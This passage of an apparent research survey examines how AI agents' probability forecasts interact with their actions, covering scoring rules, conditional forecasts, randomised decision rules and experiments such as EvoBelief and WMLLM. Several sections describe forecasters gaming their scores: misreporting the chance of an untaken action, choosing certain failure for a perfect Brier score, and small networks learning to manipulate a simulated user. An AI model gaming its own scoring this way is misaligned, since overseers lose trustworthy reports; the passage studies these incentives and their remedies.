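where $q'$ is the slope. If the best report is between 0 and 1, its error is therefore the slope times its distance from 50%. At the ends of the range, the error can't be larger than this. In the bug-fix example the limit is $0.5\times0.5=25$ points, and the actual error is 20. If the slope were 0.2 and the fixed point were still 60%, the agent would report 63.3% when the actual chance was 60.7%, so a weak influence does little harm.

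For events with two outcomes, a different score can make the error as small as desired. Every proper score has a convex function $G(p)$ that gives the expected score of an honest forecast. The general form of the equation above is $p-q=q'\,G'(p)/G''(p)$. With $G(p)=e^{50p}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is always 1/50, so a slope $q'$ of at most 0.5 keeps the error within 1 point. But the penalty for a small mistake is proportional to $G''$, so it is about 4,200 times larger near 67% than near 50%. An agent trained with this score would have little reason to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any score that keeps the error small, the penalty for a small mistake varies greatly with the forecast.

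With three or more outcomes, such as "passes", "fails" and "crashes", no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. If researchers know only an upper limit on the influence, and that limit is small, the smallest error they can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated effects, the report with the best Brier score differed from the actual probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Real effects could be much weaker or stronger than the simulated ones.

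Another approach is to penalise misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from the true probability. One of Chan's models has the same formula as the bug-fix example. If the expected audit penalty in that example is $0.5(p-0.6)^2$, the best report falls from 100% to 70%, and with a penalty ten times as large it falls to 61%. No finite penalty brings it to exactly 60% while the forecaster also receives a strictly proper score. Replacing the score with a fixed payment does, because the report then affects only the penalty. But the auditor would need to know the probability that the forecast was supposed to provide, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalise software in this way.

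Chan also uses a different standard of honesty from Oesterheld and colleagues. In a second model, confident forecasts pull the probability towards 50%, for example because a leading candidate's supporters stay at home. If the candidate would have a 90% chance without a forecast, publishing 90% reduces that chance to 64%. Chan treats 90% as the honest report, but by Oesterheld and colleagues' standard it is wrong because it isn't a fixed point.

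Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing how the forecaster learns. The forecaster treats the current chance of success as given, reports it, and repeats the process, instead of looking for the report with the best score. In the bug-fix example, a first report of 90% leads to a 75% chance, a report of 75% leads to 67.5%, and the reports approach 60%. In the bank example, starting at 50% leads to a forecast of 10%, while starting at 70% leads to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

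### A forecast for each possible action

Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a health authority that introduces social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing it always happens. An outbreak therefore follows any forecast of 50% or less and never follows a higher one. This is possible because the authority's response changes abruptly at 50% instead of continuously. The solution is a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an outbreak under each action. Here, that chance is 0% with distancing and 100% without it.

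This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Both assumptions can fail for an agent. If forecasting a 95% chance of success makes an agent check less carefully while it runs a database migration, the forecast changes the result even though the action is still "run the migration". *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. If the forecast is that they won't enjoy a restaurant, they might order something cheap there, which would make the forecast more accurate.

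Even when both assumptions hold, the decision-maker sees only the result of the action it chooses. Hudson and Boeken et al. both use an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. With honest forecasts it takes A, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the decision-maker takes B and the expected loss is about 0.19. The forecaster gains by lying about A, and nobody finds out because the decision-maker never takes A. Over many repetitions, the forecasts for the actions taken would be perfectly calibrated, since B does succeed 25% of the time.

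*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring fails because the forecast determines which outcome anyone observes. Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will be honest about the best action. Boeken and colleagues considered a wider range of reactions to forecasts and proved that a forecaster can gain by misreporting its forecast even for the action that the decision-maker takes. This can happen when accurate forecasts lead the decision-maker to take an action whose result is hard to predict, and certain inaccurate forecasts lead to one whose result is easier to predict.

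### Choosing actions at random

A decision scoring rule can restore the incentive to be honest if the decision-maker chooses partly at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the standard version, which divides an ordinary proper score by the probability of the action taken. If the decision-maker takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, and $\ell_a$ is the expected loss of the forecast for that action, the total expected loss is

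$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{\ell_a}{\pi_a}=\sum_a \ell_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action is more likely. In Othman and Sandholm's example, reporting 20% for A instead of 50% now adds $(0.5-0.2)^2=0.09$ to the expected loss, even if the decision-maker takes A only 5% of the time.

The rule requires the decision-maker to give every action some chance, including bad ones. If the decision-maker takes B 5% of the time, overall success falls only from 50% to 48.75%. But if B deleted a customer's only copy of their data, even a 0.1% chance would be too high, and the decision-maker would probably refuse to carry it out. A forecaster that expected this refusal could safely misreport.

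Rare actions also make the scores vary widely. The loss for an action with a 5% probability is multiplied by 20, so a few cases can dominate the average. Hudson points out that training on arbitrarily small probabilities would take arbitrarily large amounts of data. The decision-maker also has to know the exact probabilities, which is possible for a program with a random number generator but probably not for a person who only sometimes follows advice.

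### Other ways to remove the incentive

Another way to stop an agent from preferring certain failure is to reward success as well as accuracy. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being correct and the model states this honestly, the expected reward is

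$$q-q(1-q)=q^2.$$

If action A from the first example is an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, it now earns 0.36, while B, which is certain to fail, earns 0.

Whether the model does better by choosing A depends on both the score and its weight. If the logarithmic loss replaced the Brier loss, A would earn $0.60-0.67=-0.07$, so the model would again do better by choosing B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this problem to the logarithmic loss being unbounded, but the Brier loss, which is bounded, can cause it too. If the Brier loss counted three times as much, A would earn $0.6-3(0.24)=-0.12$, again less than B. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that even with equal weights, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. The paper also tests reducing the weight of the Brier loss to a third, which raises the reward for that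 correct answer to 2/3.

Boeken and colleagues have a similar method for choosing among actions. The forecaster receives whatever the decision-maker gains from the result, plus a proper score too small to make a worse action more attractive. To set the size of this score, someone has to know the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions. They also have to put a value on every outcome, which is easy for "tests pass" but hard for "the user is better off".

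Their second method subtracts the uncertainty that no forecaster could avoid. If someone can repeat the action $n$ times under the same conditions, and a share $\hat p$ of the runs succeed, a forecast $f$ receives the loss

$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

On average this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so honest forecasts for A and B both have an expected loss of zero. In the bug-fix example, the best report becomes 60%. Two runs are enough in principle, though more would make the estimate less noisy. The method suits software, where runs can often be repeated. However, the scoring only removes the reason to prefer B, so the agent still needs another reason to prefer A.

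Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. If there are two, each receives its own score minus its rival's. Steering the decision towards a predictable action then gives no advantage, because that action is easier for the rival to predict too. Hudson proves that with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, without having to take bad actions at random. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but two copies of a language model may not. Copies might also make the same mistake, which their relative scores wouldn't show.

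### Whether forecasters learn to manipulate

The theorems show what would maximise a forecaster's score, but a real agent may never find that strategy. Hudson tested whether small neural networks would learn it in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The networks' forecasts influenced which action a simulated user took, and training adjusted the networks partly according to how this influence affected their accuracy. Networks trained without a rival became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about all actions on average, and the user's gains levelled off early. Networks trained to beat a rival didn't develop this problem. Training with a rival also reduced the problem in networks that had already learned to manipulate the user.

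The experiment shows that networks can learn to manipulate when training rewards them directly for influencing the decision. Most language-model training doesn't take a forecast's effect on the world into account in this way. Hudson suggests other ways manipulation could arise, such as a model searching for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers repeatedly keeping the models that score best.

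The evidence from language models is weaker. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues experimented with rewards that a model could exploit by deliberately answering wrongly, but that they did not show concrete evidence of this on practical datasets. Those models were answering questions, not choosing among actions over many steps. None of these studies reports a language-model agent choosing a worse action to improve its forecasting score, so the concern is still theoretical for such agents.

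### Choosing the action with the best prediction

Even an agent that has no interest in its score can make forecasts that look too optimistic, because it chooses the action with the best prediction. Some predictions are too high by chance, and the agent is more likely to choose those actions. Suppose an agent considers several changes to a program, none of which would have any effect. Its predictions of the gain are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest prediction will be too high by an average of 0.56 points if the agent considers two changes, 1.54 if it considers ten, and about 2.07 if it considers 32.

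Usually some changes really are better than others. If the true gains vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of ten changes will have a predicted gain of 2.18 points on average and an actual gain of 1.09. Choosing the highest prediction is still sensible, but the agent should expect only half the gain it predicts. Halving each prediction's distance from the average before choosing would avoid this bias without changing the choice. Bansal and colleagues' forecasters needed the same kind of correction when they predicted the effects of machine-learning changes.

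In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) observed this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over territories called supply centres. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. At each movement phase, an agent considered several sets of orders, and a language model predicted the board after each set. The agent chose the set with the best predicted board. A program that imitates human players controlled the other six countries, and a rules engine calculated the actual results.

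The model was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 320,000 recorded phases. When its input included the other players' orders as well as the agent's, the agent did better with more candidates, and with ten it did nearly as well as when the rules engine evaluated them. When the input included only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing. In a test with up to 32 candidates, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the actual gain didn't. The model's predictions apparently captured too little of the real difference between candidates, so the agent mostly chose candidates whose gains the model had overestimated.

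A version trained on less data was much less accurate without the other players' orders. In movement phases, it predicted the whole next board correctly 23.6% of the time when given everyone's orders and 1.6% when given only the agent's.

Ni and colleagues also found optimism that did not come from choosing the best candidate. They had a fixed policy play from 500 starting positions, once in the real game and once in a game imagined by each language model, which saw only that policy's orders. They then replayed the orders from the imagined games in the real one. A game counted as a success if the player had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. In the real game, the policy succeeded 65.0% of the time.

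| Language model | Success in imagined games | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

Three of the models made the policy look about 18 points more successful than it was, even though nobody had picked the best of several plans. The fall to around 40% is larger because it reflects both the models' optimism and the use of orders fixed in advance, which could not adapt when opponents responded to the real board. No model received a reward for its score in these games, so the study is evidence of mistaken predictions, not of manipulation.

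Measured results can be too optimistic for the same reason as predictions. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly edit a prompt or program, test each version on the same tasks and keep the one that scores highest. That version was probably lucky on those tasks, so its score is likely too high. If the agent predicted that its final version would solve 80% of tasks, someone should check this on new tasks.

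### Separating the forecast from the choice

The simplest remedy when testing an agent's world model is to have a separate forecaster, such as a copy of the agent, predict the result after the agent has chosen its action. If nobody sees the forecast until the action is finished, the forecaster can't choose B or change the chance of success, so neither worked example applies. However, an agent that uses forecasts to choose its action has to see them first, which lets the forecaster influence the choice. The forecaster might also care about the decision itself, such as whether its own proposal wins. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, developed scoring rules for experts with such interests. A separate forecaster also doesn't prevent the optimism that comes from choosing the action with the best forecast, which arises even when every forecast is sincere.

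Keeping scores out of training removes the direct reward for manipulation. But a company that compares twenty agents and deploys the one with the best Brier score could still select one that avoids uncertain tasks. Publishing the success rate next to the score would expose an extreme case, since an agent that always chose B would have a perfect Brier score and no successes. A more sensitive check is to have all the agents forecast the outcomes of the same actions, chosen by someone else.

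Randomly executing some of the actions an agent rejected would show whether its forecasts for them were accurate. In a sandbox, researchers can restore the saved state and run these actions without affecting the agent's work, so the main drawback is the extra computing time. With real users, they would have to limit the random choice to acceptable actions, and forecasts for the excluded ones would remain unchecked. Data on the acceptable actions would also accumulate slowly. If an agent picked at random from ten candidates in 10% of its decisions and took its top choice in the rest, it would take each of the other nine about 1% of the time, or ten times in 1,000 decisions.

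Random execution can also distinguish the two kinds of optimism in the Diplomacy study. If forecasts are accurate on average for randomly chosen actions but too high for the agent's favourites, the likely cause is choosing the action with the best forecast. If they are too high for both, the forecaster is too optimistic in general. For this comparison, researchers need to record a forecast for every candidate action before the agent chooses.

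## Whether stating predictions makes an agent better

Stating predictions may make an agent better in three ways. Writing a prediction could lead it to choose a better action, comparing the prediction with the result could correct its later beliefs, and training on the errors could improve the underlying model. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent could learn a lot from its wrong predictions even if writing them never improved the action that followed.

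### Predictions as part of a scientific routine

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns to which a particular protein binds. In each round, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and a predicted score range before writing the code. After a separate program scored the code, the agent had to explain any difference from its prediction before trying again. Smith made the agent save a file at each step because agents that were only told to follow the scientific method skipped predictions or wrote their hypotheses afterwards.

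The routine appeared to work. One of the agent's programs had an average AUROC of 0.842 for telling sequences that a protein binds from other sequences, across data for 132 proteins. STREME, a standard tool, averaged 0.803. To test whether the routine was responsible for this result, Smith preregistered an experiment that removed its parts one at a time, and later added more versions. Every version used the same model, GLM-4.7, and had ten runs.

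| Version | Average best score after 15 programs | Scores inside the predicted range |
|---|---|---|
| Full routine | 0.794 | 49% |
| Full routine with a fixed worksheet | 0.807 | 56% |
| Feedback reduced to one overall score | 0.832 | 59% |
| No lasting notes on what causes what | 0.849 | 61% |
| No comparison of prediction with result | 0.854 | 32% |
| No predictions | 0.843 | |
| Only the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 | |
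| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 (expected) | |

The agent's average score was 0.049 higher with both its predictions and its notes on likely obstacles removed. Smith calculates that ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, so this is weak evidence that predicting did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. The full routine used about 111 million tokens per run, while 15 independent attempts used about 15 million.

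These scores came from 15 synthetic test cases, which the agents could overfit. On a separate benchmark with 53 proteins, the best programs from the full routine, the shortest prompt and the independent attempts scored almost the same, at 0.877, 0.874 and 0.876 respectively.

The paper gives no confidence level for the ranges, so it is harder to tell how bad the predictions were. Coverage of 61% would be about right for 60% intervals but very poor for 90% intervals. Agents in some versions may also have given wider ranges than in others.

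The direction of the misses is more informative. In four of the five versions with predictions, most of the scores outside the predicted range fell below it, whereas a central interval at any level should miss equally often on both sides. This suggests that the agents were too optimistic, but they may instead have given a range around the most likely score. Scores would fall below such a range more often than above it, because a bug can lower a score by more than a good idea can raise it.

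Coverage didn't improve during a run, although the agents could read their earlier predictions and results. It was lowest in the version that skipped the comparison, so comparing may have made the predictions somewhat better. But the agents in that version also wrote some of the best programs, so any improvement in the predictions didn't lead to better programs.

Smith's single-author preprint tested one model, mainly on one task. That is too little evidence for its conclusion that agents can't accurately predict outcomes from information about the problem and a history of past predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the best model correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of ideas.

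### Predicting several actions before choosing one

Smith's agents predicted the score of an idea they had already chosen. A prediction has a better chance of improving an action if the agent makes it for several candidates and then picks one. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built an agent that does this. A language model predicts what each candidate action would lead to, and an evaluator gives the predicted result a cost $C_k$ from 0 to 100, based on progress and risk. Each candidate then gets the weight

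$$w_k=\frac{e^{-C_k/10}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/10}}.$$

If two candidates cost 30 and 50, their weights are 88% and 12%. In a final call, the model receives the predictions and weights, and either picks a candidate or writes a new action.

The researchers compared this agent with ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons and then takes the one action it proposes. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the success rate rose from 20.1% to 65.7% with a Gemma model and from 14.9% to 28.4% with Qwen3.5-9B. On ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments in text, the success rate with Qwen fell from 34.4% to 32.2%. The new agent also had a memory of earlier tasks, which ReAct lacked, so the gains may not come from prediction.

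ITP-I, an older method in which the agent imagines future steps before acting, is a better guide to what looking ahead achieves without that memory. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it beat ReAct in three of six combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen on ALFWorld, it cut the success rate from 14.9% to 6.7%. Wrong predictions can make an agent reject a good action. When an agent compares two costs, an error of up to 6 points in each can hide a true difference of up to 12.

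### Turning a wrong prediction into a rule

A wrong prediction can be useful if the agent learns from it. EvoBelief, a system Wang and colleagues presented in October 2026, stores these lessons as rules about the environment and leaves the language model unchanged. Each rule has the form "if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ follows".

Before acting, the language model predicts the result of each candidate action. If the observation contradicts the prediction, or if a decision depends on something unknown, EvoBelief forms one or more hypotheses. For example, a door that stays shut might need a different key or a second push. The system then either runs an experiment or waits for an ordinary step that happens to test a hypothesis. It sets in advance which results would count for and against each hypothesis, so one result can support one hypothesis and refute another. The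 possible verdicts are "supported", "counterexampled" and "inconclusive".

In EvoBelief, a hypothesis usually needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects before it can influence a decision. The event that suggested the hypothesis doesn't count as support, and neither does a success that came from using it. If later evidence contradicts the hypothesis, EvoBelief first narrows it to the cases that still have support. If too little support is left, the hypothesis loses its influence until new evidence restores it. Repeated counterexamples can retire it completely.

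In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug. EvoBelief had learned from bread and lettuce that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. It predicted that cooling the mug from across the kitchen would do nothing, so it went to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. Without learning, the same system predicted that the mug would cool, saw that nothing happened and was still stuck after 50 decisions.

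Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with this non-learning version and with WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns from wrong predictions but has no comparable test for new rules.

| Benchmark and model | Without learning | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 52.2% | 64.4% |
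| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% |

When every system also had a memory of earlier steps, EvoBelief led the version without learning by 11 to 22 percentage points and led WorldEvolver by 4 to 10. Across all eight comparisons with WorldEvolver, five differences were not significant. The evidence that learning from wrong predictions helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that EvoBelief's strict testing helps.

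EvoBelief's predictions improved too. On 1,500 new ALFWorld steps, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 65.7% without learning to 76.1%, and on ScienceWorld from 60.1% to 64.1%. WorldEvolver's predictions were exactly right slightly less often than those of the version without learning (60.6% and 59.9%), but WorldEvolver completed more tasks in seven of the eight settings.

In these tests, ITP-I did worse than ReAct in all eight settings, while EvoBelief without learning did better in five and worse in three. Asking an unchanged model for predictions therefore seems to be an unreliable way to improve its actions.

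### Which part of the loop earns the gain

Wang and colleagues removed parts of EvoBelief and tested it in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Only one of three keys works, and after 20 episodes the working key changes without warning. They used different sets of episodes for the two groups of tests.

| Version | Episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|
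| No learned rules | Set 1 | 0.4% |
| No experiments | Set 1 | 0.4% |
| Full system | Set 1 | 79.2% |
| Learns rules but never acts on them | Set 2 | 57.1% |
| Acts on a rule after one supporting case | Set 2 | 68.3% |
| Full system | Set 2 | 69.6% |

The system needed experiments to succeed, but much of their benefit came from exploration. In one episode, 12 of the agent's 14 decisions were experimental steps, after which it only had to drop the key and lift the box. This explains how the agent could succeed 57.1% of the time without acting on any rules. Acting on the rules added 12.5 points. Waiting for independent support added only 1.3 points, which the researchers report as a null result. MiniGrid always responds the same way to the same action, so one observation is strong evidence. A single observation would be weaker evidence in software with tests that fail at random.

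Dropping old rules let the agent recover when the working key changed. In one series, the rule for the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief stopped using it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 through experiments and its ordinary choices, and an experiment in episode 26 established a rule for the green key.

The gain had different sources in the household and science simulations. EvoBelief ran no experiments in ALFWorld, the household simulation, so its rules came from ordinary steps. In one setting, the rules changed 324 decisions, and the predicted effect followed in 82% of them. In ScienceWorld with GPT-5.4, rules guided only 14 decisions in 90 tasks. EvoBelief solved 28 tasks that the version without learning failed, and failed 12 that the other version solved, so the rules can't explain most of the difference. The 424 experimental steps are a more likely cause.

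EvoBelief's most striking result was in a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to work out a formula linking a property of a crystal to the frequency that activates a reactor. It completed 10 of 12 easier tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other agents completed none. In one task, it ruled out 18 rival formulas, predicted 3,309.5 Hz for a new crystal, and found that the reactor activated at 3,310 Hz. But EvoBelief had a program that fitted the formulas to the measurements, and the other agents had no equivalent. It also completed none of ten tasks when it had a formula from other laboratories and could not run experiments.

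Learning from predictions can harm an agent's performance if the predictions are judged incorrectly. In a task about growing plants, an early version of EvoBelief discarded a correct rule about soil nutrients because nothing had grown in the right soil. Plants also need a seed, and the agent couldn't see seeds once they were in the ground, so the soil might have had no seed in it. That version completed none of its six tasks. The revised version counted a missing plant as evidence only after the agent had planted a seed and waited long enough, and it completed 19 of 24 new tasks. The revision also fixed two other problems, so this change may not account for all of the improvement.

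### Training on prediction errors

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, train a model to predict before it acts. In their main task, Qwen3-8B designs molecules that should do well on five properties at once, such as how easy they are to make. It can submit 3,000 molecules to a scoring program. In the version they train, it must predict all five properties and the overall score before each submission. The reward for a submission is

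$$r=0.8\,s+0.2\,(1-D),$$

where $s$ is the molecule's score, rescaled for training, and $D$ is the prediction error. The second term also gives the model some reason to choose predictable molecules, since reducing the error by 0.2 makes up for a score that is 0.05 lower.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Score of the best molecule (average and standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|
| Single attempts, no predictions | 4.09 ± 0.20 |
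| Single attempts, with predictions | 4.15 ± 0.23 |
| Agent with tools, no predictions | 4.07 ± 0.11 |
| Agent with tools and predictions | 4.33 ± 0.09 |
| Agent with tools and predictions, after training | 4.39 ± 0.13 |

Most of the improvement came before any training. Adding predictions raised the agent's score by 0.26, about four times the standard error of the difference. Training added 0.06, less than one standard error. The experiment also had no version trained on the molecules' scores alone, so even a clear gain from training would not have shown that the prediction errors caused it.

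The gain from adding predictions may come more from comparing them with results than from writing them. The prompt told the agent to make this comparison before it proposed another molecule. With single attempts, where the model couldn't compare, adding predictions raised the score slightly for Qwen3-8B and lowered it slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. Confirming that the comparison matters more would take a version in which the agent makes predictions but never sees them again. The agent with predictions also proposed more valid molecules (39% against 30%), so it wasted less of its budget.

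Li and colleagues also report that scores rose by 3 to 8% on three mathematical construction problems, and that success on ALFWorld rose from 30.0% to 43.6%. In one passage, they write that the comparison system for the construction problems differed only in not having to predict, but in another they write that it also had no training on prediction errors. These results therefore can't separate the benefit of predicting from the benefit of that training.

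Training can improve predictions. WMLLM's errors fell as it trained, and Zuo and colleagues' training on tool outputs made an agent's unprompted predictions more accurate. Smith doubts that rewarding accurate predictions would lead to better work, because it gives the agent a second target with no guaranteed link to doing the task well. The small gain from training in the molecule task doesn't rule out Smith's concern.

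### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training has a clearer effect on calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with none, one or both of those paragraphs removed. One version received a reward only for correct answers. Another received the same reward minus the Brier loss of its stated confidence. As a control, the paper trained a separate model to estimate how likely the first version's answers were to be correct.

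| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

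After training on correctness alone, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. These results would be expected if the model claimed near certainty for every answer. The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

The separate confidence model also removed most of the error, and it didn't change the answers. So on familiar questions, the calibration reward had only a small advantage over this control. The advantage was larger on six other datasets, where the model trained with the calibration reward better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Using one model also takes less compute than training and running two.

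Better calibration didn't make the model more accurate on the questions it trained on. The model gives its confidence after its answer, so the confidence can improve the outcome only if a later step uses it, such as a vote that gives confident answers more weight. The paper reports that this kind of voting helps. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Both methods are for answering questions, so they don't show whether an agent would use its confidence to choose better actions over many steps.

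### Why the results differ

The systems differ in whether a wrong prediction can change a decision. In Smith's experiment, a program kept each new version if its score improved, regardless of what the agent had predicted, and the agent didn't have to act on its explanation of a wrong prediction. In EvoBelief, a rule that has passed its tests can automatically replace the agent's chosen action. Bui's method for handling complaints also ties the agent's next action to the recorded probability.

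The experiments also differ in whether the agent or a program interprets a wrong prediction. In Smith's experiment, a program calculated the scores, so the size of each miss was certain, but the agent had to work out the cause. A low score could come from a bad idea or a bug in the code. EvoBelief uses code to decide the result of each test and whether it counts as evidence for a rule. Checking by code can't be essential, however, because WMLLM's agent improved by comparing predictions with results itself. It predicted five properties separately, so it could see which one it had misjudged. Smith's agents predicted only an average score, which gave them less to learn from.

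The gain also depends on what the comparison system can already do. In the two versions of MiniGrid tested above, EvoBelief without learning almost never succeeded, leaving a lot of room for improvement. In a third version, where it succeeded in 49% of episodes, the full system's lead was 32 points instead of 79. On ALFWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, giving both versions a memory of earlier steps cut EvoBelief's lead from 24 points to 11, probably because the memory supplied some of the same information as the rules. In the molecule task, the agent without predictions did no better than single attempts, so predictions may have helped partly because that agent was using its tools badly. Smith used a stronger comparison, 15 independent attempts with a program to pick the best, and it did better than the full routine. Wang and colleagues gave each system only one attempt per task, so their results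 don't show how EvoBelief would compare with several independent attempts at the same total cost.
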